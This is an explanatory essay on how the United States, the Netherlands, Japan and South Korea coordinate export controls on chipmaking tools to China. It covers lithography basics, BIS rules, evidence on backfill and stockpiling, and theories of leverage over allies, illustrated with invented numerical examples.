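# Allied coordination on semiconductor export controls: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

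## Why controls on chipmaking tools need several governments

Export controls forbid firms to send certain goods abroad, or to certain buyers, without their government's permission. The United States has used them since 2018 to slow China's progress in advanced computer chips, and has focused much of that effort on chipmaking tools, the machines used in a chip factory, or fab. American firms sell only some of the tools a fab needs. A Dutch company and several Japanese ones sell most of the rest, and they follow their own countries' export laws, so the US government has spent years trying to get the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt controls like its own.

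Five companies account for an estimated 80–85% of world sales of chipmaking tools, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five in 2024, 39% of their combined revenue. South Korea has a different stake because its memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, run large fabs in China that need the same tools.

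### How a chip is made, and who sells the machines

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The ASML guide *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the steps that follow. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate (the mask, or reticle), and its optics shrink the pattern onto the resist. Developing washes away some of the resist, and an etching machine uses gas or a chemical bath to cut into the film where the resist has gone. The chipmaker may also fire charged atoms into the silicon to tune how well it conducts.

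Other machines clean and inspect the wafer during this cycle, which repeats for each layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres (billionths of a metre).

The leading toolmaker varies from one step of chipmaking to the next. The House Select Committee on the CCP estimates that ASML has about 83% of the lithography market. Its competitors, Nikon and Canon of Japan, are strongest in machines for older kinds of chip. None of the three big American toolmakers competes in lithography. Tokyo Electron had 91% of the market for machines that coat and develop photoresist in 2025, according to the research firm Envalith, which puts the company's share of dry (gas) etching at 23%. Its main rivals in etching and deposition are Lam and Applied Materials, and Applied has one of the widest product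 ranges in the industry. In wafer cleaning, Tokyo Electron and Lam compete with Screen, a specialist from Kyoto.

KLA sells most inspection and measurement equipment. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) puts its share of that market at 73.8% in 2025, with Applied Materials next at 9.8%. The Henry Fund (2026), at the University of Iowa, puts KLA's share at about 60%, probably because it defines the market more broadly, but also sees no credible competitor of KLA's size. Sales of all types of chipmaking equipment came to $136.2 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. ASML sold $27.5 billion of this, about a fifth, followed by Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron and KLA.

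The United States could make inspection very difficult for a Chinese fab on its own authority. But it has no major lithography company to restrict, and if it stops Lam from selling an etching machine, Tokyo Electron may be able to sell one instead, which the industry calls backfill. Chinese toolmakers can't yet fill the gap. They held 14% of their home market in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, mostly outside lithography. As of October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP judged that China had not produced a commercially viable deep-ultraviolet lithography machine. Chinese toolmakers are gaining, however, and TechInsights found that they benefited in 2025 as foreign suppliers reduced their presence in China.

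### EUV and immersion DUV lithography

Two kinds of lithography machine matter most in the dispute. Immersion DUV lithography uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), projected through a layer of water. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm, and ASML is the only supplier. ASML gives the standard formula for the finest detail that a machine can print in one exposure:

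smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 stands for everything else about the process, and physics sets its floor at 0.25. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* supplies the apertures. The best immersion machines reach 1.35, which would be impossible without the water, since in air the figure cannot exceed 1. EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, or 0.55 in the newest type. They need mirrors in a vacuum, because a lens would absorb the light. At the theoretical limit, then:

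- immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm
- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10 nm
- newest EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.55 ≈ 6 nm

EUV has the weaker optics and still wins easily, because its wavelength is about fourteen times shorter. Real fabs work somewhat above these limits.

A fab can make a "7 nm" chip without EUV. Names like "7 nm" are labels for a generation of technology, and nothing on the chip has to measure 7 nm. The tightest wiring on such a chip repeats roughly every 40 nm. One immersion exposure can at best print lines 36 nm wide with gaps of the same width, a repeat of about 71 nm, which is too coarse. If the fab prints half the lines, etches them, and then prints the other half in the gaps, the repeat falls to about 36 nm, which is fine enough. Engineers call this multiple patterning. Some versions split the pattern four ways or use deposited spacers in place of some of the exposures.

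Using 193 nm light instead of EUV means extra work on every critical layer. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, by Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es, describes the many masks and passes that 193 nm light requires and that EUV was meant to reduce. Each pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so a smaller share of the finished chips work. The House Select Committee on the CCP nonetheless concluded that ASML's best immersion models can be used to make 5 nm chips, and in some cases 3 nm chips, at reduced yields. An older model, the NXT:1980i, can be used to make 7 nm chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has 7 nm lines, although the Netherlands has never let an EUV machine go to China.

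A commercial chipmaker with access to EUV would have little reason to work this way. China's government has put an estimated $100 billion into the industry through a single state investment fund, and it may well tolerate the waste to get AI processors that it cannot freely buy abroad. Chinese output is still small by American standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), which argues for tighter controls, cites a report that Huawei is making 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR AI chips in 2026. The foundation estimates that, adjusted for quality, this is less than 1% of the production of US-designed chips.

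Multiple patterning also shifts work from lithography to deposition and etching, because each split of the pattern needs more of both. A government that wants to block this route has to consider American and Japanese machines as well as Dutch ones.

### The basic terms of export control

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether to license particular exports of chips and chipmaking tools. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one of the five big toolmakers asked BIS for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22, returned 32 without action and had not decided the other 32 when the House Select Committee on the CCP saw the data.

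A list control applies to a described item, whoever buys it. After BIS added chips above a certain performance level to its Commerce Control List in October 2022, exporters needed a licence to ship them, whether the buyer was a university in Shanghai or an arms maker.

An end-use control restricts an item according to what it will be used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (section 744.23 of the US export regulations) requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary air filter, if the exporter knows it will help to make chips at a Chinese site that produces advanced ones. The same filter can go to a car plant without a licence. The control's weakness is that it depends on what the exporter knows. The United States required a licence for the NXT:1980i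 only when the buyer was a selected advanced fab, and Chinese orders for the machine nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, purportedly for fabs that make older chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that some of these machines could end up on advanced lines, so it prefers countrywide controls.

An end-user control applies to a named buyer. The main American example is the Entity List, which BIS uses for foreign organisations that it reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS added SMIC to the list in December 2020.

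Under a presumption of denial, officials normally refuse the application. This is the usual policy for the Entity List, according to *Export Controls Broadened with New 50 Percent Rule*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS treated SMIC more leniently, applying the presumption only to tools "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below and judging everything else case by case, which helps to explain the 110 approvals. A machine that can make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips is not uniquely required for either. The policy can also depend on the nationality of a fab's owner. In its 2025 text, section 744.23 sets a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs and a presumption of approval for fabs whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

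### The US rules of 7 October 2022

Most of the later bargaining with allies goes back to one set of American rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 7 October 2022 in the press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. Under the rules on chips, exporters now needed a licence to send China high-performance chips, computers that contain them, and various goods for supercomputers. BIS also extended its claim of jurisdiction to some chips made abroad.

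On the manufacturing side, BIS put certain chipmaking tools on the control list and added an end-use control on supplies to advanced Chinese fabs. A fab counted as advanced if it made any of these:

- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nm or below, with transistors that rise above the flat surface of the silicon
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm half-pitch or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

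BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for fabs owned by Chinese entities, and reviewed those for fabs owned by multinationals, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, case by case. It also required licences for goods that would help China build its own chipmaking tools. And it barred "US persons", which includes American citizens and companies, from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, even when the equipment was foreign and otherwise outside US jurisdiction. The restrictions on tools took effect the same day, those on US persons five days later, and those on chips on 21 October.

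The published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), gives the reasons, and AI is prominent among them. BIS cited China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, run autonomous military systems, improve the design of nuclear and other weapons, and monitor its own citizens with AI surveillance tools. For the controls on chipmaking tools, BIS relied more on concerns about weapons programmes and the difficulty of telling civilian from military buyers in China, though it tied these controls to the same advanced systems. A year later, BIS wrote more bluntly in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China wanted advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United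 States and its allies.

BIS had briefed and consulted close allies beforehand, but it acted without them. In the rule, BIS called the new chip control unilateral and promised to replace it if an international export control body adopted one. The Foundation for American Innovation counts 9 to 11 months between the American controls on tools and the Dutch and Japanese ones, and argues that such lags let Chinese fabs stockpile machines. The United States then revised its own rules roughly once a year until December 2024. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written in 2026, found no substantive update after that date and reported that Congress had begun to draft controls itself.

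### Main events since 2018

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for the later BIS rules |
| 2019 | The Dutch government lets ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to China lapse |
| December 2020 | BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List, with a lenient licensing policy |
| August 2022 | BIS adopts multilateral controls on some advanced semiconductor technologies |
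| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China |
| January 2023 | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reach an informal understanding on tools |
| July 2023 | Japan's new licence requirements for chipmaking tools take effect |
| September 2023 | Dutch licence requirements for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines take effect |
| October 2023 | BIS revises its rules on both chips and tools |
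| December 2024 | BIS claims jurisdiction over many foreign-made tools, but exempts most Dutch and Japanese exports |
| August 2025 | BIS announces that Samsung and SK Hynix will lose their standing clearance to bring US tools into their Chinese fabs |
| October 2025 | The House Select Committee on the CCP urges country-wide bans, imposed on allied tools if allies do not agree |
| April 2026 | Members of both houses of Congress introduce the MATCH Act, which would set allies a deadline to match US controls |

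## How allied firms take the sales that US firms lose

Backfill is a legal sale by an allied firm that replaces one the US government has barred an American firm from making, as when Tokyo Electron sells an etching machine to a buyer that Lam may not supply. The sponsors of the MATCH Act use the word this way in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), a press release from Senator Pete Ricketts's office, where they argue that allied companies are backfilling American tools because US controls are stricter than allied ones.

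Tokyo Electron already had Chinese customers and would have won some of these orders even without the US controls. Only the extra sales count as backfill, and nobody can directly observe which ones those are.

Better enforcement can reduce smuggling, which breaks the exporting country's law, but not backfill, which is legal until the ally changes its rules. Backfill also differs from reselling. US rules already cover re-exports of American goods, but a Japanese-made etching machine is a separate product under Japanese law. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) on the MATCH Act nonetheless describes the gap as allies buying American technology and reselling it to China.

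A fab that stockpiles before an expected rule takes effect buys from all suppliers, including American ones, and buys less later. A Chinese toolmaker may also win an order that an American firm lost, in which case no allied firm gains and allied controls would not have helped.

### The argument for allied controls

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A control on a tool holds a fab back only if the fab cannot get a good enough substitute.
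2. Dutch and Japanese firms sell good enough substitutes for the tools that the United States restricts.
3. So a control that the United States applies alone moves revenue from American firms to allied ones, and the Chinese fab loses nothing.

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the controls, like a chain, are only as strong as their weakest link, so allies must match the American rules. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, share much of this reasoning but put more weight on American restraint. They argue that Chinese fabs are replacing American tools with Chinese and third-country ones, and that Washington should limit further unilateral controls and consider new incentives for allies to join. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for their report.

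The first premise is roughly right, though "good enough" is a broad term. A fab that has tuned its process to one company's machine needs time to make another's work as well, and that delay can be useful to Washington even if the fab eventually succeeds. Some evidence also suggests that US controls have hurt China even without a full set of allied controls. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published in 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that earlier US controls had reversed Chinese progress in NAND memory and smartphone chip design, though it left open how long the setbacks would last.

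The second premise holds fairly well for etching, deposition and cleaning tools, but it is weak for inspection, where KLA dominates, and it doesn't apply to lithography, where there is no major American supplier to replace. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* describes the October 2022 controls as blocking American tools that had no foreign alternative. Even so, *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (Allen and Benson, 2023) called the decision to move first and alone "a major diplomatic gamble".

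Even if both premises hold for most tools, the conclusion may not follow, because tools are complements as well as substitutes. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. A fab with nearly all of these machines still can't make the chip. ASML told the House Select Committee on the CCP that its immersion machines could reach 3–5 nm only in combination with advanced deposition and etching equipment.

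### An invented fab that needs ten types of tool

Suppose a Chinese fab needs ten types of tool. Only American firms make types A, B and C. American and allied firms both make the other seven, and Chinese firms make none. Every wafer has to pass through all ten types, so the scarcest one sets the output of the line:

output = the smallest of the ten capacities

The fab wants to process 10,000 wafers a month on a new line.

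If the United States restricts only the seven shared types, allied firms supply all seven, American firms keep selling A, B and C, and the fab still gets its 10,000 wafers. Backfill completely defeats the control, and American firms lose the revenue from the seven types without any effect on the fab.

If the United States restricts all ten, allied firms can still offer seven, but the capacity of A, B and C is zero, so the fab produces nothing and has no reason to buy the other seven. Allied firms lose business even though their own governments have restricted nothing.

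Now suppose the fab expected the rule and, before it took effect, bought enough of A, B and C to make 4,000 wafers a month. It will buy enough allied tools to match that capacity. The control will have cut output by 60%, but an analyst who sees in the trade data that allied sales to the fab continued after the American ban might conclude that the control had failed.

The American monopoly may also wear away. If an allied firm brings out its own version of A and someone later copies B, output stays at zero because C is still missing. When someone copies C as well, output jumps to 10,000. A control that rests on a few tools can therefore look solid until shortly before it fails, which is a reason to want allied controls on the other seven tools even while the American controls are working.

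Substitutes can also be worse than the original. If C is an inspection machine and an inferior version lowers the share of working chips from 80% to 50%, the fab needs 16,000 wafers to get as many good chips as it would have got from 10,000. It also needs 60% more of every other tool. The control then makes chips more expensive to produce, but a government with enough money can cover the extra cost.

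In practice, a Chinese company can also often buy A, B and C for an older production line, or through a firm that BIS has not yet listed.

### Sales to restricted Chinese buyers

The most detailed evidence on backfill comes from an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee obtained sales data from the five big toolmakers for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. It called a Chinese buyer "restricted" if the buyer or a known parent was on any of three US lists: the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, or a Treasury list that limits investment. Some sales to restricted buyers therefore needed no export licence, and the committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

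Between 2022 and 2024, the three American firms' sales to buyers already on a list fell by 56%, to $786 million, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such buyers more than tripled. In 2024, ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion.

Backfill could explain only a minority of the allied firms' gains, since their sales rose by at least $2.8 billion while the American firms' sales fell by about $1 billion. ASML earns most of its money from lithography, where it could not have been replacing an American firm. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is therefore a rough ceiling on what the big allied toolmakers could have backfilled to these buyers in 2024. The true figure is probably well below that, since Tokyo Electron would have made some of the sales anyway. The data don't cover smaller Japanese toolmakers, such as Screen.

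The lists of restricted buyers also grew. BIS added YMTC, China's largest maker of NAND memory, in December 2022, so an allied firm that sold YMTC the same number of machines each year would show a jump in sales to restricted buyers. The same effect should have raised the American figures, so their fall is good evidence that the rules restricted American firms more. This evidence is less clear, however, because one of the committee's footnotes gives a 16% rise in American sales to already-restricted buyers over the two years, while the main text gives a 56% fall. Even with the footnote's figure, the contrast with the allied firms is large.

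Lam and KLA together earned 20% of their 2024 worldwide revenue from Chinese companies that were on a US list by February 2025, while ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19%. Sales to companies that were already listed at the time made up 2% of revenue for the two American firms and 9% for ASML and Tokyo Electron. Up to 2024, then, the American firms sold heavily to much the same buyers as the allied firms, but mostly before the US government listed those buyers.

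Lam is the clearest case. From 2023 to 2024, its sales to buyers that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies on a list by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that Lam moved business to new companies that were replacing the restricted ones. If so, Lam itself recovered some of the sales it had lost.

### Stockpiling in the trade data

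Total sales to China point to stockpiling more than to backfill. CSIS compared the China revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA with that of ASML and two Japanese firms, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, from 2016 to 2024. The American firms' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year, and ASML and the two Japanese firms also did better in China than elsewhere. If allied firms had been taking American business on a large scale, American revenue in China should have stagnated while allied revenue grew.

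CSIS thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese fabs were buying ahead of controls they expected. The chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, and a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" the following month. Lithography sales are a useful check on this explanation because a surge in them can't be backfill. By number of machines, China's share of ASML's immersion lithography sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

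Fear of controls was probably not the only cause. Some toolmakers told the committee that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, which freed them to ship Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. China was also building many fabs for older chips and would have needed more tools in any case.

Customs figures are a poor measure of backfill because they record the country a machine comes from, regardless of who owns the factory. China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking tools from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025, according to a Nikkei analysis reported in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. These totals don't separate backfill from stockpiling and ordinary growth. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports that imports from Singapore rose by more than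 17% in 2025, to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled, to $3.4 billion.

These Southeast Asian machines come from American firms rather than foreign competitors. KLA and Applied Materials have plants in Singapore, and Lam's largest factory is in Malaysia. CSIS found that the three firms' tool sales to China were 1.1 times US tool exports to China in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024. By 2024, about two-thirds of their sales to China did not appear in US export statistics. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift abroad began as a legal way around controls that applied only to shipments from the United States.

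World market shares can also mislead. The Netherlands' share of the lithography market rose by 11 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Japan's share fell by about as much. One ally was taking business from another. CSET's data also do not show where the machines went.

### What American suppliers lost

In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of controls from everything else affecting exporters. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to its lists and used a database of supply relationships to identify those organisations' American suppliers. They then compared these suppliers, over the three years before and after each listing, with American firms of similar size in the same industry that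 also exported to China but had no listed customer.

The affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier and totalled about $130 billion across the 156 in the share-price sample. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison firms. The suppliers also dropped more of their unlisted Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared these customers would pass goods on. The study found no sign that they made up the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later study of mutual funds by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, again found that suppliers' share prices drop immediately after controls.

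The earlier study also examined whether foreign suppliers gained from backfill. Firms in allied economies (including the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) that supplied listed Chinese companies saw their revenue rise by about 14–17% relative to similar firms. Their profits did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Across all non-American suppliers, the effect on revenue was much smaller and barely detectable.

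This is the best statistical evidence that allied firms gain when the United States acts alone, but it covers all industries, and Crosignani and colleagues call the evidence on foreign purchases suggestive. The revenue figures are for each firm's worldwide sales, so they don't show that the extra money came from China. The American companies' accounts end in 2022, too early to say much about the October 2022 rules. The toolmakers' own sales data are more relevant to those rules, even though they lack a proper comparison group.

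Listed Chinese companies also took on more Chinese suppliers, and more recent figures suggest that this shift is now cutting into allied sales. The top five Japanese toolmakers' combined sales to China fell by 10% in the year to March 2026, the first fall on record (TrendForce, *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop*, 2026). The end of stockpiling may explain some of that fall. But Chinese-made machines accounted for about 35% of the tools installed in China's fabs in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier (Wang, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, 2026). The share was about 23% by money spent, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026).

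Chinese toolmakers' gains vary by type of tool. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts Chinese firms' share of the world market in 2025 at 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools and 9.8% for deposition tools, but only 0.2% for lithography tools. A Japanese ban on etching and deposition tools, where allied firms have most easily replaced US sales, would increasingly send orders to Chinese firms. Chinese fabs still have almost no other supplier if the Dutch ban sales of lithography tools.

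## How dependence on US technology gives leverage over allies

Leverage here means the ability to get an ally to adopt an export control that it would not have chosen by itself. The US government can't order the Netherlands or Japan to ban a sale, but if they refuse, it can threaten to withhold the American parts and software that their toolmakers use. It can also offer rewards.

### Hubs and chokepoints

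*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the best-known theory of this kind of power. In this account, newcomers to an economic network tend to connect to members that already have many connections, partly because a service is worth more when everyone else uses it. A few members become hubs that the rest can hardly avoid. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them against other countries.

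A government with access to a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To exploit a network hub, a government needs physical or legal authority over it, and domestic laws and agencies that can use that authority. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could both monitor this traffic (the panopticon effect) and exclude countries from it (the chokepoint effect). On the internet, the United States gathered intelligence on a huge scale because so many hubs were on its territory, but it lacked the institutions to make American internet companies cut other countries off.

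Farrell and Newman expect countries to have to work together when several of them control the hubs. Chipmaking tools largely fit that description, with chokepoints under Dutch law (ASML), Japanese law (Tokyo Electron's machines for coating and developing photoresist) and American law (KLA's inspection machines). The United States also supplies parts and software that go into allied machines. If US law can be applied to those machines, Washington has a chokepoint over the allied toolmakers and, through them, over China.

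The network part of Farrell and Newman's theory fits less well. ASML dominates lithography because its machines are extremely hard to make, and much less because chipmakers all want to use the same system. Farrell and Newman distinguish network power from the older idea that a country is vulnerable if it relies on another's goods and has no substitute. ASML's need for an American part looks more like this older kind of dependence. A bank gains little by leaving SWIFT unless other banks leave too, but a toolmaker can replace a part whether or not other toolmakers do, provided someone can make the replacement.

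The panopticon effect is also weaker here because orders for machines don't all pass through one place. American officials can still learn a lot, as the House Select Committee on the CCP did from the toolmakers' sales data.

BIS can write rules with worldwide effects, but it has become less able to negotiate them. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026) describes the departure of many staff, including experts who had negotiated earlier deals, and a sharp cut in staff-level contact with foreign governments.

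Farrell and Newman have since become more worried about how others will respond. In July 2025, their essay in *WIRED* applied to American power the term "enshittification", which the writer Cory Doctorow coined for the way online platforms treat users worse once they are locked in. A month later, *The Weaponized World Economy* (Farrell and Newman 2025) argued that the age of weaponised interdependence had only now truly begun, because other countries were doing to the United States what it had done to them. This means that China can threaten the Dutch and Japanese governments too.

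### Why allies give way more easily than adversaries

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) describes a general pattern in which countries concede more to allies than to adversaries, although allies threaten them less often. It introduces the pattern with two cases. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, but Iraq still refused to leave Kuwait. In 1991 and 1992, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, and a new Israeli government agreed to freeze the building of new settlements.

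Drezner explains this by how much future conflict each side expects. A government that expects many more conflicts with the country threatening it will resist, because giving way now would weaken it later. An ally expects fewer conflicts and gives more weight to the immediate costs. The country making the threat also has less reason to start a dispute with an ally, so it does so only when the ally would lose much more than it would. In those cases Drezner expects significant concessions. The same country will threaten an adversary even when the difference in costs is small, and will usually get little.

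How much more a threat would hurt an ally than the United States depends on what Washington threatens. If it cut ASML off from all American parts, it would also hurt American chipmakers, who have no other source of EUV machines. Banning American parts only in machines bound for China would hurt the United States much less, so the Dutch government has more reason to believe that threat.

The pattern also depends on the countries continuing to see each other as allies. CSIS points to steep US tariffs on European goods and repeated US threats to invade a NATO member. If the Dutch government expects more disputes like these, it has reason to treat each concession on ASML as a precedent. Drezner's argument implies that it will then concede less.

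### How a leading country makes its demands believable

Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, looks at the same problem from the side of the country organising the sanctions. Usually one country leads and the others are tempted to free ride. The leader therefore links their cooperation to another issue through a threat or a side payment, which works only if the others believe the leader will follow through.

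Martin argues that a country leading sanctions is more believable when it accepts high costs itself or works through an international institution, because it would lose face by backing down. In data on 99 cases of sanctions since 1945, costly measures coincided with high levels of cooperation. The causation could partly run the other way, since a government may be more willing to accept high costs when it already expects its allies to follow.

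The October 2022 rules fit half of this argument. The United States showed that it was serious by restricting its own toolmakers' sales months before the Dutch and Japanese governments acted, but no international institution backed the rules.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) suggests that the lack of an international organisation to support allied coordination matters. Of 110 sanctions episodes, 61 involved no international cooperation and only ten involved significant cooperation. Coalitions without the support of an international organisation were fragile and did worse than a country acting alone. Members agreed to take part but later drifted away, so the target could wait for the coalition to weaken.

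Drezner measured success by whether the target made concessions, but the chip controls can succeed without any from China if they keep chipmaking machines out of its fabs. Even a coalition that lasts only a few years may therefore be useful. The danger is that if a member drops out, its firms will sell China the machines that the other members withhold.

American threats against allies have also failed to convince because of domestic politics. In 1982, the Reagan administration threatened its NATO allies with a trade war to make them join sanctions on the Soviet Union. Martin notes that American firms lobbied heavily for weaker sanctions and that members of Congress introduced bills to end the unilateral measures, which suggests that Congress would not have supported a trade war. In 2026, the sponsors of the MATCH Act are pressing the administration to go further, which makes an American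 threat over chipmaking tools more believable than the 1982 threat.

### The most that an ally will accept

Three economists have turned these ideas into a formal model. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, study a dominant country that makes demands on foreign firms and governments over which it has no legal authority. The target complies only if it does at least as well as it would by refusing:

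value of keeping access − cost of the demand ≥ value of refusing and losing access

What economists call a participation constraint limits how much the dominant country can demand. It can demand more by combining threats, such as withholding both semiconductors and access to dollar payments, because the target would then lose several relationships at once if it refused on one issue.

The dominant country gains most from a demand that places little burden on the target but has large effects elsewhere. Clayton and colleagues give the example of American pressure on European governments and firms to stop using Huawei equipment. They assume that the technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so each European customer that rejected it would also discourage buyers whom Washington couldn't press directly.

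How much the target loses when it refuses depends on how easily it can find substitutes. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, derive a formula for the loss, measured in logarithms:

loss = β / (σ − 1) × ln(1 / (1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on inputs the dominant country can withhold, σ measures how easily the target can switch to other inputs, and β measures how strongly its output responds to its inputs. The logarithm is about 3.0 when Ω is 95% and about 1.9 when Ω is 85%, so a ten-point fall in the share removes more than a third of the leverage. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), by the same three economists, similarly argues that a small alternative supply of a single input can greatly weaken a near-monopolist's threats.

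The formula applies only when σ is greater than 1. At 1 or below, the target needs every input and can't produce anything if it loses one. A lithography machine with an irreplaceable American part is closer to this case, so the part gives Washington leverage far out of proportion to its price.

An ally may gain overall from accepting a demand, but the terms can still favor the country that made it. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) cites the political scientist Stephen Krasner's argument that a dominant country can leave everyone better off while choosing the arrangement closest to its own wishes. The Dutch government, for example, could want some controls on ASML and still object to Washington's preferred list.

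### An invented ally decides

Suppose the United States asks an ally to stop its toolmaker from selling certain machines to China. If the ally refuses, the United States may impose its own ban on the same machines. The numbers below are invented, and each point stands for the same amount of benefit or harm to the ally.

| | Ally joins | Ally refuses, US acts | Ally refuses, US does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
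| Lost sales | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Ally's own security gain | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Chinese retaliation | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Blame from the toolmaker and voters | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| US side payment | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost control over its own rules | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−10** | **−13** | **0** |

If the ally is sure that the United States will do nothing, it refuses unless the side payment exceeds 12 points, and the current offer is 2. If the chance of US action is *p*, refusing costs the ally 13*p* points on average, so with the current offer it joins once *p* is above 10/13, or about 77%. At a 50% chance, Washington would need to offer more than 5.5 points to win it over.

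When US action is certain and fully effective, the ally loses the 10 points of sales and gains the 3 points of security whether or not it joins, so those two rows no longer affect its choice. Joining brings 3 more points of retaliation and 1 more of blame, but the ally receives 2 points in payment and avoids losing 5 points of control over which machines to cover and when to grant exceptions. It comes out 3 points ahead, and would join even without the payment.

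A toolmaker's lost sales are therefore a strong argument against joining when the American threat is weak, but nearly irrelevant when the threat is certain to work. Chinese retaliation matters in both cases. If China would punish a willing ally with 8 points of harm instead of 4, joining would do the ally 14 points of harm in total, and it would rather let Washington impose the ban and take the blame.

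The result also depends on whether the American ban works. Suppose the toolmaker can avoid half of the ban's effect, so that the ally loses only 5 points of sales and gains 1.5 points of security. Refusing then leaves the ally 9.5 points worse off even if the United States is certain to act, which is slightly better than joining.

### Designing around American technology

The main objection to using leverage is that each use gives other countries a reason to escape it. Farrell and Newman made this point in 2019, and saw a greater risk of rapid change from allies than from China or Russia, because European countries are the most likely to control important hubs or be able to build alternatives. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that also hit European firms, and European officials began to explore ways of financing trade outside the American financial system. Farrell and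 Newman thought these efforts might have little practical effect in the short term.

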